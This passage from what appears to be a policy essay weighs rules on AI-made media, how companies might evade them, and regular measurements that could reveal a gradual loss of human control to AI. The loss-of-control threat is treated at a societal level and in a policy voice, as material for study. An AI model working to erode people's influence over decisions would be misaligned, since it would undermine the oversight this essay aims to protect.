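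Media companies would have a strong incentive to evade these rules if AI-made work were cheaper. They would report the figures themselves and could credit a human author with a book that AI had written. They could also publish from a country with weaker rules, so Sahoo wants an international body to coordinate standards. The rules shift the burden to the assemblies and regulators, who would gain a lot of power over what people could read and watch. A government that took control of them could use the same permits to silence its critics.

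### Tracking influence

Regular measurements, such as those RAND has proposed, would make a slow loss of control easier to notice if they measured the right things. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has suggested tracking how well its models predict text before their final training. This could help governments judge how fast AI is improving, but it would not show whether people can still change a decision.

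Organizations that would look bad have a reason to distort the figures, especially if a poor result leads to penalties. Without penalties, they would report more honestly, but the figures would be easier to ignore. Legislators would still have to correct the problem, and they may have lost influence themselves. But measurement is cheap, and governments that want to follow Davidson's advice and respond later have the most reason to begin now, because a figure for people's influence in 2035 will mean little without one for 2026 to compare it with.
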